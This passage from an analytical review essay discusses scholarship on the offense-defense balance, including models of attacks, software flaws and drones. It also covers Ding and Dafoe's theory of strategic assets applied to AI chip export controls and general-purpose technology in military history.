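
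E[S] = the sum over all points of max(0, aᵢ − B × min(M, D/N))

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with ten points, a 2:1 ratio of attackers lost to defenders overcome, and a limit of 1 on the force that fits at each point. If each side has a force of 1, the defender has 0.1 at every point. The attacker sends everything to one point, loses 0.2 there, and gets 0.8 through. With forces of 2, the attacker fills two points and gets 0.6 through at each, for a total of 1.2. With forces of 4, it fills four points but gets only 0.2 through at each, for a total of 0.8. With forces of 5, the defender has 0.5 at every point, and nothing gets through because the attacker would need more than 1 at a single point.

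The last result means that, in this example, a defending force of 5 stops an attacker of any size, because the limit on crowding applies however many troops are waiting behind. Real attackers can send those troops in later, but Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that their models have only one round and so can't represent reinforcements or attacks in waves. They expect that adding more rounds would not usually change the basic pattern, but say they have not explored this in depth. They also report that the mechanism in the invasion model still holds when they allow for reinforcements and more realistic losses. This supports the general shape of the curve, but gives much less support to the exact point at which a defender becomes safe.

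Their historical case is the Allied landing in Normandy in 1944. A long deception campaign kept the Germans unsure where the landing would come, so they had to spread their troops along the coast. The Allies outnumbered them at the beaches but still suffered several times as many casualties, and on Sword Beach they were already short of room. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that Germany could have held every plausible landing site if both sides had had much larger forces. If both forces had been much smaller, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve their aims. The case fits the model well, but it is one battle at one level of force, and the comparisons are hypothetical. A real test would need many invasions with armies of different sizes relative to the front.

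### Missiles and drones

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the curves for armies and software flaws look alike because in both cases the defender has to cover many places where an attack could succeed. While the defender's coverage is thin, extra investment lets the attacker exploit places with little or no cover, which they call gap exploitation. Eventually the defender covers every place as fully as possible and leaves no gaps to exploit, which they call defensive saturation.

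Saturation protects the defender only if two further conditions hold. Full cover at any one place must stop an attack there almost completely, and the attack as a whole must fail if it fails everywhere. Together these conditions are enough to produce OD-scaling, although it could arise in other ways. They are more useful than either model alone because an analyst can check whether they apply to a new weapon.

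Missile defence probably fails the check. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that relies on interceptor missiles, and borrow a formula from the operations researchers Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress. If each interceptor has probability P of destroying its target, and each missile that gets past has probability Q of hitting the ship, the expected number of hits is:

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

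Suppose interceptors work half the time and every missile that survives hits the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce five hits, and a hundred against a hundred produce fifty. The share that gets through stays the same, but whether the ship sinks depends on the number of hits, so growth on both sides keeps favouring the attacker. (The published formula for calculating success from a ratio omits a division by R*, but the number of hits still rises in proportion to D, so the error does not affect the conclusion.) Saturation would require something like a solid wall of interceptors around the ship, but they would start colliding long before that, and a ship can carry only a limited number.

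Garfinkel and Dafoe are less sure about drone swarms, where they call OD-scaling plausible but far from certain. In 2019 an attack by a large armed swarm was still speculative, and the only military swarms they knew to be in development were not designed to carry munitions. Defensive drones could hover, coordinate their movements and attack several intruders one after another, so they might fill the air around a target in a way that interceptors cannot. They add that the result matters less if defenders rely on guns or other weapons instead of swarms.

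### From manuscript to special issue

The 2018 manuscript already formally analyzed the offense-defense balance and, according to GovAI, also explored several military applications of AI. By 21 May 2019, the date of a preprint on FHI's website, Garfinkel and Dafoe had adapted the paper for the special issue. The preprint was 9,998 words long and had a footnote relating it to the other contributions. The journal published the final version online three months later.

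Todd Sechser, Neil Narang and Caitlin Talmadge introduced the issue, which treated AI as one emerging technology among several. Horowitz wrote about whether autonomous weapons would encourage states to strike first, and Talmadge about whether new technologies make a war that has already begun more likely to escalate. Other contributors covered 3D printing and nuclear programmes, arms control for hypersonic missiles, and the weaknesses armies acquire when they depend on computers. Because each of the other articles dealt with a different way technology could threaten stability, Garfinkel and Dafoe's could concentrate on the offense-defense balance and leave out surprise attack and escalation.

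AI comes into the argument late. It is not among the keywords, which are offense-defense theory, emerging technologies and strategic stability. It appears in the last sentence of the abstract and in the introduction's outline of the final section, but not again until the sixteenth of the article's 28 pages, in a discussion of tools that search for software flaws. Loss of control does not come up. A reader with no interest in AI could follow and judge nearly everything in the article, which is presumably part of why the topic suited the journal.

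Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss AI mainly in the last part, where they explain how technology can shift the balance. It can create a new form of conflict, as computers did with cyberattacks, or change how an existing form works, as machine guns and barbed wire did before the First World War. It can also give both sides more of what they already have, an effect they argue scholars had neglected. Copying software costs little and computing power keeps getting cheaper, so AI may increase the number of drones or searches for software flaws much faster than any government could add soldiers.

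Four months after the article came out, Garfinkel and Dafoe reversed its order for a different audience. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) opened with AI and with American officials' statements about its military importance. The commentary appeared on *War on the Rocks*, a website that many national security officials read, and the note at the end described Garfinkel as a doctoral student in international relations at Oxford.

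The commentary also makes an argument that the journal article does not. The political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished between arms races in quality and arms races in quantity. The dreadnought, a new type of battleship, changed the quality of navies in the early twentieth century, and Britain and Germany then competed to build more of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that changes in quantity are easier to forecast. Armies discover the tactics for a new kind of weapon partly by trial and error in war, whereas adding more of a familiar weapon may have regular effects that a model can capture. They make this argument cautiously, and admit that AI's greatest effect may come from a change in quality that nobody has foreseen.

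Shortening the argument for the commentary removed an essential condition. In the commentary, the defender will eventually discover every discoverable flaw and leave the attacker with none to exploit. According to the article, this happens only if search tools become good enough to find most of the flaws in a system faster than developers introduce new ones. A policymaker who read only the commentary would not know about this condition.

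### The forecast and the evidence of 2025 and 2026

The software model assumes that the number of flaws is fixed, that nobody adds new code during the search, and that finding a flaw is equivalent to fixing it. These assumptions affect how well its results apply to real computer security.

Any given program has a finite number of flaws, so the problem with the first assumption is mostly practical, in that the last flaws may be extremely hard to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that they found the same mechanism even when they allowed for diminishing returns on effort. But if finding the last tenth of the flaws takes more resources than any defender has, it matters little in practice that defence would eventually win.

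New code is the more serious problem. Suppose a defender has cleared all ten flaws and an update then introduces four more. If each side puts in an effort of 2, the attacker can expect one zero-day from the update. If each puts in 10, the attacker can expect none, because the defender finds all four at once. So saturation is still possible with new code if, as the article requires, defenders can find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. AI now affects both rates, because it helps people write software as well as inspect it.

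The model has no delay between discovery and repair. In reality, the developer has to write a patch, and then thousands of organisations have to install it. Some never do, and others run old equipment for which no patch exists. A published patch can even help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. This does not contradict the formula, which covers only flaws the defender has not discovered, but it means that successful attacks could continue even if no zero-days remained.

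In 2019 Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote that people still consistently found flaws that automated tools missed. By 2025 and 2026 AI systems were finding previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including some that years of human inspection had missed, and both attackers and defenders were using such systems. This bears out the premise of their forecast, that AI would scale up the automated search for flaws. When they wrote, the evidence consisted of a few research papers and a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

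It is much harder to tell whether they were right about who benefits. The model predicts a surge in discoveries on both sides of the peak, since the attacker and the defender find more in either case. Determining which side a system is on would require knowing how often the defender already knows about attackers' discoveries, and whether further searching of the same code still turns up much. The article gives no dates and no estimate of N, so either a few bad years or a few good years for defenders would fit the theory.

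The answer probably also varies between systems. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that an offense-defense balance is always specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, and this applies within cybersecurity too. The maker of a popular web browser can search its code with the best available AI and send fixes to users within days, while a hospital with fifteen-year-old equipment can do neither. The browser may be close to saturation and the hospital's equipment still far from it.

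The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but if both use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. In the extreme case, where equal effort always turns up exactly the same flaws, the attacker gets no zero-days at any level of investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous for this reason. The overlap also suggests that access to AI systems matters a great deal. Defenders who have the same systems as attackers, or get them earlier, may avoid much of the period when attackers have the advantage. An attacker who alone has a better system would instead gain an advantage.

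### Could a stronger offence leave states better off?

Garfinkel and Dafoe declined to say whether a shift towards offence makes war more likely. Most of the literature holds that it does, but they cite work by the political scientist James Fearon suggesting that when attacking is easy, the outcome of a war is less predictable, which deters cautious leaders. Dafoe returned to the subject with Trager and Daniel Bressler, a doctoral student at Columbia, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. They examine how well off states are rather than how often they fight, because an expensive peace can also harm a state.

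Bressler, Trager and Dafoe extend the model in Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018). In the simplest version, two identical states each have one unit of resources a year, spend part of it on arms, and decide whether to attack. While they are at peace, they divide the disputed issues equally and keep spending on arms indefinitely. If they fight, the loser disappears, and the winner takes everything and never needs to arm again.

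Higher arms spending can make attacking more attractive by lowering the value of peace, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each state spends 0.2 a year on arms, the disputed issues are worth 0.2 a year in total, and each state values next year at 90% of this year. Peace is then worth 0.9 a year, or 9 in all. Suppose also that the loser's territory is worth 0.5 a year to the winner and the war costs the winner 0.15 a year. Attacking is better than peace if the chance of victory is above about 59%. If arms spending rises to 0.3, the value of peace falls to 8, and a 52% chance of victory is enough.

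In the fuller versions of the model, states choose how much to arm, and a war consists of a series of operations. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe find that states' welfare follows a U shape as offensive advantage grows. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to deter an attack. As offence gains, deterrence requires larger armies, so welfare falls even while states are at peace. Eventually war breaks out, and beyond that point further offensive advantage makes states better off. They spend most on arms when attack and defence are evenly matched, because an extra division affects the odds most then. They spend less when offence is far ahead, because being the attacker matters more than having a slightly larger army. Wars also take fewer operations, because an early success is more likely to be decisive.

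Their main historical examples are the warring states periods of Japan and China. Japan spent more than a century in civil war because no warlord could conquer and hold large areas. Around the end of the sixteenth century, new weapons and better military organisation made this possible, and unification brought over 250 years of peace. In China, the state of Qin conquered all its rivals in nine years, ending a period of war that had begun in 475 BC. The second example is less encouraging because the benefit in the model comes from a conquest that lasts, and the Qin dynasty fell within about fifteen years, followed by another civil war.

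The three authors themselves urge caution. They write that states are best off when defence is strong, and that joining together by agreement is better than conquest. They also list wars that the attackers expected to win quickly but that became long struggles, including Austria-Hungary's invasion of Serbia in 1914, Germany's of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's of Iran in 1980. This is close to Grauer's question about leaders who misjudge the balance, and it considerably weakens the optimistic half of the U. A government that wrongly expects a quick victory goes to war and still suffers the losses of a long one. Even a quick war can be very destructive if nuclear weapons are used.

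If the U-shape is right, it complicates a debate that members of the AI safety community have had outside the journals. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that the offense-defense balance rarely changes, citing the lack of a long-run trend in death rates from conflict. A forum reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objected that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. The model gives a reason to agree, since a shift towards offence could raise deaths by causing wars or lower them by shortening wars, and in a heavily armed peace it might show up only in military budgets.

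The paper seems never to have been published in a journal. Dafoe lists it without one, and GovAI's page for it doesn't name one either. The American Political Science Association's preprint server has versions from May 2021 and October 2024, and the later one carries a notice that it had not been peer reviewed.

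## Strategic assets: a theory of economic statecraft in Security Studies

Garfinkel and Dafoe had asked what happens when rivals put more and more resources into the same technology. In Dafoe's next article on technology in a security studies journal, he and Ding asked which technologies deserve those resources. The article appeared in *Security Studies* in June 2021 and belongs to the study of economic statecraft, the use of trade, investment and subsidies for foreign policy ends.

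Governments support goods they call "strategic" with money, trade protection and ministers' attention. Industries therefore have a strong incentive to claim the label, and officials have no agreed test for refusing it. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept lists of strategic goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Nikita Khrushchev joked that even buttons were strategic, because a soldier without them would have to hold up his trousers and could not use his weapon. Almost everything is of some use to an army, so a good test has to consider more than military usefulness.

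### Earlier answers

The most familiar test of whether an asset is strategic is its military significance. The buttons qualify under this test, but civilian industries that have large, slow effects on national power do not.

Other scholars looked at substitutability, or how easily a country could replace a good or do without it. In a 1963 book, the economist Mancur Olson studied British food supplies in the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars. Britain's enemies tried to cut off its imported food, but farmers ploughed up pasture to grow grain and people changed what they ate. Olson concluded that a good's strategic importance depends on how much it costs to replace, and that no good is strategic by nature. Substitutability explains why a country might fear for its imports, but not why it would want to lead an industry whose products it could safely buy from several friendly countries.

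Strategic trade theory, which economists developed in the 1980s, does explain that. In a well-known example by Paul Krugman, the market for a new airliner has room for only one manufacturer. Boeing or Airbus would earn 100 by building it alone, but each would lose 5 if both built it. Boeing has a head start, so it builds and Airbus stays out. If European governments offer Airbus a subsidy of 10 to build, Airbus gains 5 even if Boeing builds too, so it will build regardless. Boeing would then lose money by building, so it withdraws, and Airbus earns 110. The subsidy has shifted a profit of 100 from Boeing to Airbus. But the theory measures gains only in money and doesn't cover blockades or battles.

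### Importance, externality and nationalization

Ding and Dafoe build their own test on externalities, the economist's term for effects on people who have no part in a decision. A factory that trains engineers also benefits the firms they later move to, but its owners ignore that benefit when they decide how many to train, so they train too few. An externality is rivalrous if one country's gain leaves its competitors behind. According to the published abstract, leaders should treat an asset as strategic when it has important rivalrous externalities and firms or military organisations will not behave in the best way for society on their own. Ding and Dafoe put this as a product:

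Strategic level of asset = Importance × Externality × Nationalization

Importance covers economic and military value. Externality is the size of the effects that the people in charge of the asset ignore. Nationalization here means the extent to which those effects stay within one nation instead of spreading to others, not state ownership.

| Asset | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Result |
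|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine guns | High | Low | Makes no difference | Not strategic |
| ITER fusion project | High | High | Low | Not strategic |
| Aircraft engines | High | High | High | Strategic |

Machine guns matter greatly in war, but an army gets the benefit of the ones it buys and can decide for itself how many it needs. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building. Its discoveries could be worth far more than any company could earn from them, but the members share them, so none gets ahead of the others.

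The formula multiplies its three factors, so the result is zero if any one of them is zero. If it added them instead, high importance could make up for a lack of the other two, and bread would rank among the most strategic goods in the world, even though bakers supply it well without help from the head of government.

The machine gun is an awkward example for the formula. British battalions went to war in 1914 with two machine guns each, and the War Office was slow to see how many more they needed. David Lloyd George, as minister of munitions, ordered far more than the generals had requested. The army had misjudged the weapon and itself suffered from the shortage, so no externality was involved. If "strategic" means that something needs attention from the top of government, machine guns were strategic in 1915, but the formula misses this because it depends on armed services looking after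 their own interests.

### How the externalities arise

The article describes three "strategic logics", each a different reason why private decisions fall short of the national interest.

In the cumulative logic, an early lead makes further gains easier. A new aircraft engine takes many years and billions of dollars to develop, and much of the necessary knowledge comes from engineers' experience and cannot be copied from drawings. Only a few companies make large engines for airliners. A newcomer would have to lose money for so long that private investors might refuse to fund it, even if the country would gain overall. China was still buying Russian engines for many of its fighters in the 2010s, after decades of trying to develop its own. Krugman's airliner example also fits this logic, though it leaves out the military consequences.

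The infrastructure logic concerns assets whose benefits spread through a whole economy or military. A railway company can charge passengers and shippers, but it cannot charge every landowner whose property rises in value. It also doesn't collect the full value of the railway to an army that can reach the frontier in days instead of weeks. Wartime work on radar similarly advanced electronics that were later used in air traffic control and weather forecasting. Whoever pays for such an asset gets only part of the benefit and so tends to invest too little. These assets often fall short on nationalization because knowledge crosses borders easily, although railways stay in place. Ding and Dafoe's later article on electricity and AI develops this logic.

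An asset fits the dependency logic when it is hard to replace and a rival could cut off the supply. Before the First World War, most of the world's natural nitrates, which were used in both fertiliser and explosives, came from Chile. A German importer had no reason to pay extra for a safer source, because the importer would not bear the harm to the whole country if the army ran out of shells. During the war, the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates. Germany kept fighting partly because Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch had found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and the government financed a huge expansion of production, which let the army get the nitrates it still needed without Chile.

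An asset can fall under more than one logic, and the logics can imply opposite policies. A country with a cumulative advantage usually gains by selling abroad, since sales fund research and lower costs, but a country that wants to use a rival's dependence has to be willing to stop selling.

### The rivalry with Japan

By the late 1980s, Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips, and Americans argued about which industries their government should save. Ding and Dafoe use examples from this rivalry, which ran into the 1990s, to show how their vocabulary would have helped.

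Supercomputers and steel illustrate the cumulative logic. American manufacturers of both wanted Washington's help against Japanese competition. Steel was by far the larger industry, and steelmakers could easily claim that their product was essential for war, but many countries made it using well-understood methods. Very few companies could build a supercomputer, and a firm that fell a generation behind might never catch up. The case for treating supercomputers as a strategic asset was therefore stronger, although the steel industry had more workers and more support in Congress.

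The example of dependency is Avtex Fibers, a Virginia company that announced in 1988 that it would close its rayon plant. Most rayon goes into clothing, but Avtex was the only American source of a type used in the rocket nozzles of missiles and the space shuttle. The armed forces and NASA had to find money quickly to keep the plant open. A struggling textile mill would hardly have appeared on a list of advanced technologies. The company had no reason to consider how closing would affect the missile programme, and officials seem to have learned how much they relied on the plant only when it was about to close.

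Ada, a programming language that the Pentagon commissioned in the 1970s, illustrates the infrastructure logic. Military programmers were using hundreds of languages, which made software expensive to maintain and hard to reuse. Everyone would gain from a common language, but the manager of any one weapons programme would bear the cost of switching and get little of the benefit, so the Pentagon had good reason to step in. But commercial programmers mostly chose other languages, so the Pentagon missed out on the tools and trained people that a popular language attracts. In 1997 it dropped its general requirement to use Ada.

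Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that these cases illustrate the theory rather than prove it. They chose examples that show each logic clearly, and they already knew how the rivalry had turned out. Memory chips would have been a harder test. In 1988 they looked strategic on every count, because they were vital to electronics, the business was expensive to enter, and production was concentrated in Japan. American companies lost most of the market, but the feared dependence on Japan never became serious, because South Korea's Samsung entered the business and Intel prospered by making processors instead. An analyst applying the formula at the time would probably have scored nationalization too high.

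### From artificial intelligence to chips

An analyst who applies the formula to AI first has to decide which asset to assess. AI includes chips, data, trained models, skilled people and thousands of products, and the three factors differ between them. A company that uses AI to recommend films keeps most of the benefit, so its system is not strategic however much it earns. All three logics apply somewhere in the field. Large developers may build leads that are hard to overturn, many industries can use the technology, and nearly all of it runs on chips that few companies can make.

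Ding and Dafoe discuss restrictions on selling chip-making equipment to China, a policy in which these logics conflict. The restrictions exploit China's dependence on foreign machines. They also cost the toolmakers revenue that would have paid for research, and they give China a stronger reason to develop its own machines.

Connor Wright, summarising the article for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), concluded that AI is "not as strategic as you may think". That was a reasonable view of AI methods in 2021, when leading laboratories published much of their work and competitors anywhere could copy it, but it was never a reasonable view of the chips. Governments have since shown that they can raise nationalization by decree for the most capable models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the US government required Anthropic to obtain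 licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries discovered their dependence about as suddenly as the Pentagon had with rayon.

There is a good case that AI chips are strategic on all three factors. They are clearly important. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that only a few companies can make them and that they need a specialised kind of memory that is also scarce. The externality comes from the seller's incentives, since Nvidia, the leading designer, earns money from a sale to China while the United States as a whole bears any harm to its security. The nationalization factor is less clear-cut, because Nvidia designs its chips in the United States,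 but companies in Taiwan make them using Dutch machines, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. The advantage therefore belongs to a group of allies, and Washington can use it only if the others cooperate.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but its policy changed direction several times in 2025 and 2026. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to meet the export limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Phenomenal World (2025) reported that security experts and officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep". In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States.

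The rule that followed in January 2026 combines several of the article's logics. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application to sell H200-class chips to China on its merits. Previously, they normally refused. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from American customers, and total shipments of the chip to China may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. These conditions treat chips as a scarce input that the whole American economy needs. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, instead defended the sales by saying that they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", a cumulative argument in which foreign customers help the leader stay ahead.

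David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said that China was rejecting the H200, according to a note in Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). By November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The dependency logic offers one explanation for Beijing's reluctance, which is that a government whose supply has stopped and started within three months may prefer a worse chip that nobody can take away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a game-theoretic model with a similar result, in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation and very loose ones allow persistent evasion.

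Washington meanwhile closed a gap in the physical controls that had let Chinese companies use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that supplies Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which works out at roughly 760 H200s. The rule also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there may end up in China.

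Other countries also depend on China, which dominates the processing of rare earths, metals that go into magnets, motors and weapons. China announced broad export controls on them in October 2025, but soon agreed to suspend the controls in exchange for a one-year suspension of an American rule, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. That rule, in effect since the end of September, extended trade restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. The world market for rare earths is tiny compared with the market for chips, so a ranking by commercial value would have missed their importance, but they clearly qualify as strategic under the dependency logic.

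### Can anyone measure a strategic level?

Ding and Dafoe have good reason not to give assets numerical scores, because the ranking could depend on the choice of scale. Suppose an official rates each factor from 1 to 10. One asset gets 8, 2 and 2, for a product of 32, and another gets 3 for each factor, for a product of 27. If a colleague makes the same judgments on a scale from 0 to 9, every rating falls by one, the products become 7 and 8, and the ranking reverses. Multiplication gives a dependable ranking only if zero means a complete absence of the factor and the units are consistent, as they are for weight or money. Nobody has such units for importance, so the formula works better as a checklist of necessary conditions than as a calculation.

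Researchers can measure some of the components separately. In 1990 the political economist Theodore Moran proposed worrying about foreign suppliers when four companies or four countries control more than half of the world market, a test that AI chips easily meet. Rosemary Kelanic measures a great power's vulnerability to an oil cut-off by comparing its own oil with its strategic needs and assessing how easily an enemy could disrupt its imports. Externalities are harder to measure. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated in 2013 that American companies' research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the companies, but that is an average across many firms and would not resolve a dispute about supercomputers.

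Nationalization poses a deeper problem because it depends partly on policy. The remote-access rule and the order to Anthropic were both attempts to keep an advantage from spreading abroad. If officials justify controls by an asset's high strategic level, and the level is high because of the controls, the argument is circular. An analyst can avoid this by asking how quickly the advantage would spread if the government did nothing. An advantage in chips would probably spread slowly, since the manufacturing knowledge is hard to acquire even with the machines, but a thief could copy a trained model's files in hours.

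Even a perfect score would not settle what a government should do. Ding and Dafoe warn of "government failure." Officials may do no better with an asset that markets handle badly, because they may back the wrong company or give in to the best lobbyists. In the argument over the H200, Kessler could cite the theory's cumulative logic for selling the chip, and critics of the 2025 reversal could cite its dependency logic for withholding it. Choosing between them requires knowing how much research the sales pay for and how many years China needs to make an equivalent. The theory helps by identifying these as the facts to look for, and it gives an official grounds to turn away an industry whose only argument is its size.

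### Rival explanations and the comparison with oil

The article is mainly about what leaders should treat as strategic, while many political scientists would rather explain what leaders do. An essay from IGCC, the University of California institute where Dafoe once held a fellowship, calls for research on how some industries come to be defined as strategic, citing protective equipment during the coronavirus pandemic as an example. Such research would include the steelmakers' allies in Congress as part of the explanation, whereas Ding and Dafoe treat their influence as a source of error.

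In *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) also look inside the state. They argue that the strategies of the United States, China and the European Union depend on each one's constitutional powers and legal institutions, and criticise the usual focus on threats and relative power. Looking inside the state helps explain why the H20 chip was banned in April 2025 and the ban removed in July, which a theory of assets cannot explain. The chip was the same in both months, so any change in its strategic level was far too small to account for the reversal. Differences within the administration and the coming trade talks with China are more plausible causes.

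The 2021 article is subtitled "From Oil to AI", and others have since taken the comparison further than Ding and Dafoe did. Campanella and Haigh (2025) called chips and the data they support "the oil of the future", and preferred alliances and domestic production to export bans. In *Digital oil*, published in *International Affairs*, Russell and McGravey (2025) argue that oil is a better analogy for chips and AI than nuclear technology, the more common comparison. Private companies dominate both the oil industry and the chip and AI industry, states compete over them, and their supply chains are vulnerable. Governments developed nuclear weapons in secret, but they had to manage oil largely through companies they did not control. Russell and McGravey therefore recommend measures like those states have used for oil, including rules for a stable market and international bodies to oversee trade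 in the raw materials for chips.

In Ding and Dafoe's terms, the analogy between chips and oil captures dependency well and the other logics poorly. An army burns its oil and needs more within weeks, so an embargo works fast. A data centre that cannot buy new chips keeps running on its old ones for years and falls behind gradually. The location of oil depends on geology, whereas a determined rival can learn to make chips. Kelanic finds that great powers who fear an oil cut-off seek self-sufficiency, indirect control over suppliers or direct control of the oil itself. China has chosen self-sufficiency in chips. Direct control might be of little use, since an invader who captured Taiwan's factories intact would still need foreign machines, parts and engineers to run them.

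## General-purpose technology: a theory of military change in the European Journal of International Security

Ding and Dafoe's 2023 article applies the infrastructure logic to the armed forces. AI is often called the new electricity, so Ding and Dafoe asked how electricity had changed armies and navies. They found that very few scholars had studied this.

### Three marks

Economists call the steam engine, electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies, or GPTs (the letters stand for something else in the names of OpenAI's language models). Such a technology keeps improving for a long time, is used in most parts of the economy, and delivers its full benefits only when people change other technologies to go with it. Electric motors, for example, helped factories most once manufacturers had better machine tools and could give each machine its own motor.

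Although the 2021 article had classed aircraft engines as strategic, they do not qualify as a general-purpose technology. They keep improving and work closely with other inventions, but they have few uses. As a rough test, Ding and Dafoe note that people speak of the "computerisation" of armies but have no such word for aircraft engines.

Scholars of military innovation already knew the comparison between AI and electricity, but Ding and Dafoe complain that most of them still studied AI as if it were one more weapon. The field had drawn its theories from particular inventions, such as the aircraft carrier, and weapons are the most visible part of a war. For a single invention, it makes sense to ask whether an army can afford it and has a culture that suits it. But armies used electricity in searchlights, telephones, radios and gun controls, which made quite different demands on them. A theory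 of electrification therefore needs a cause that affects all of these uses at once.

### How the effects reach an army

Ding and Dafoe call the process a general-purpose military transformation (GMT). The technology changes many military activities instead of adding one powerful weapon, so its direct effects are broad and hard to foresee. Nuclear fission had essentially one military application, although its political consequences were complicated. Computers turned out to help with many tasks, including aiming weapons, managing supplies and breaking codes.

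General-purpose technology also has an indirect effect through industry, because a more productive economy can turn the same resources into more and better equipment. Ding and Dafoe draw on the political scientist Michael Beckley, who studied hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that more productive economies had more effective armed forces.

Both effects take a long time. Companies had bought computers in large numbers by the 1980s, but economists found little effect on measured productivity until later, because firms still had to retrain people, reorganise work and wait for complementary inventions. Ding and Dafoe expect the same delay in armed forces, which have to do these things too.

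They base their claim about the balance of power on the technology's breadth. Most of its uses are civilian, so civilian firms do most of the work of developing it and employ most of the people who understand it. Armed forces have to draw on those people, and often on the firms' equipment and technical standards. A military backed by a strong civilian industry therefore has an advantage in every application, while a military without one may manage a few well and fail at the rest. If the strongest militaries also have the strongest industries, they will keep their lead.

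The theory favours whichever state has the better industrial base, so it would predict the decline of even a leading military power if its industry had fallen behind.

### Would the gap narrow?

In *Technological change and international relations* (2019), Daniel Drezner, an IR scholar at Tufts University, had instead expected general-purpose technologies to do more to level the differences between countries than prestige technologies such as space programmes. His reason was that prestige technologies are expensive to start and depend heavily on the state, while general-purpose technologies cost less to adopt and private companies spread them.

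Horowitz made a more conditional argument in *Artificial intelligence, international competition, and the balance of power*. He argued that commercial development spreads AI quickly and narrows military gaps, provided that military algorithms are close to civilian ones. If the important military uses are purely military, or if only the richest countries and companies can afford the computing, the early leaders gain instead. Ding and Dafoe quote the first half of this argument in the body of their article and acknowledge the point about computing in a footnote, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks in the body.

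Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz about what holds an army back. Horowitz's "adoption capacity" theory focuses on the money and organisational upheaval that an innovation requires. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy was so committed to battleships that it used the carrier's planes mainly as spotters for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and turned the carrier into a floating airfield. In Horowitz's account, success can make a leading military slow to change. Ding and Dafoe accept that organisation matters for each innovation, but argue that the industrial base matters for all of them together.

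Horowitz's own railway example gives Ding and Dafoe some support. Every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and supply large armies quickly. The equipment spread faster than the ability to use it. Ding and Dafoe similarly do not count the purchase of a single dynamo, an early electrical generator, as successful adoption.

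### Electricity goes to war

Early writers on military electricity mostly imagined terrible weapons. An 1889 publication predicted engines that would deliver electric shocks on the battlefield. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from a distance and make guns obsolete. The electrical technology that armed forces adopted was much less spectacular. Searchlights protected harbours at night, telephones and radio carried orders, and electric circuits fired naval guns. The dreadnought relied on electrical communications and range finders to control its heavy guns from one place. In the First World War, Britain tracked German submarines by their radio signals and deciphered the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States.

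The evidence on timing comes mainly from two applications, each with an early and a late case.

| Application | Introduced | First used in war | Widely adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900 (Britain) | 1904–05 | 1914 (Britain) |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | 1938 (Germany) |
| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s (Britain) | First World War | 1914 (half of Britain's battle fleet) |
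| Electrically powered miniguns | 1950s (United States) | Vietnam War | 1960s (United States) |

After Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British navy took 26 years to build what Ding and Dafoe, quoting a historian, call a "patchy global network". The US Navy took 15 years to integrate radio fully, partly because senior officers resisted it as a threat to their authority on board their own ships.

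The last row of the table is weaker. An army that bought the minigun, a fast-firing gun with several barrels, in the 1960s was buying a new weapon rather than catching up with the gun circuits of the 1870s. Ding and Dafoe also date the end of the electrical transformation to the Second World War, after which they expect the transistor to begin another. By their own definition, the minigun was introduced too late to count as part of the electrical transformation.

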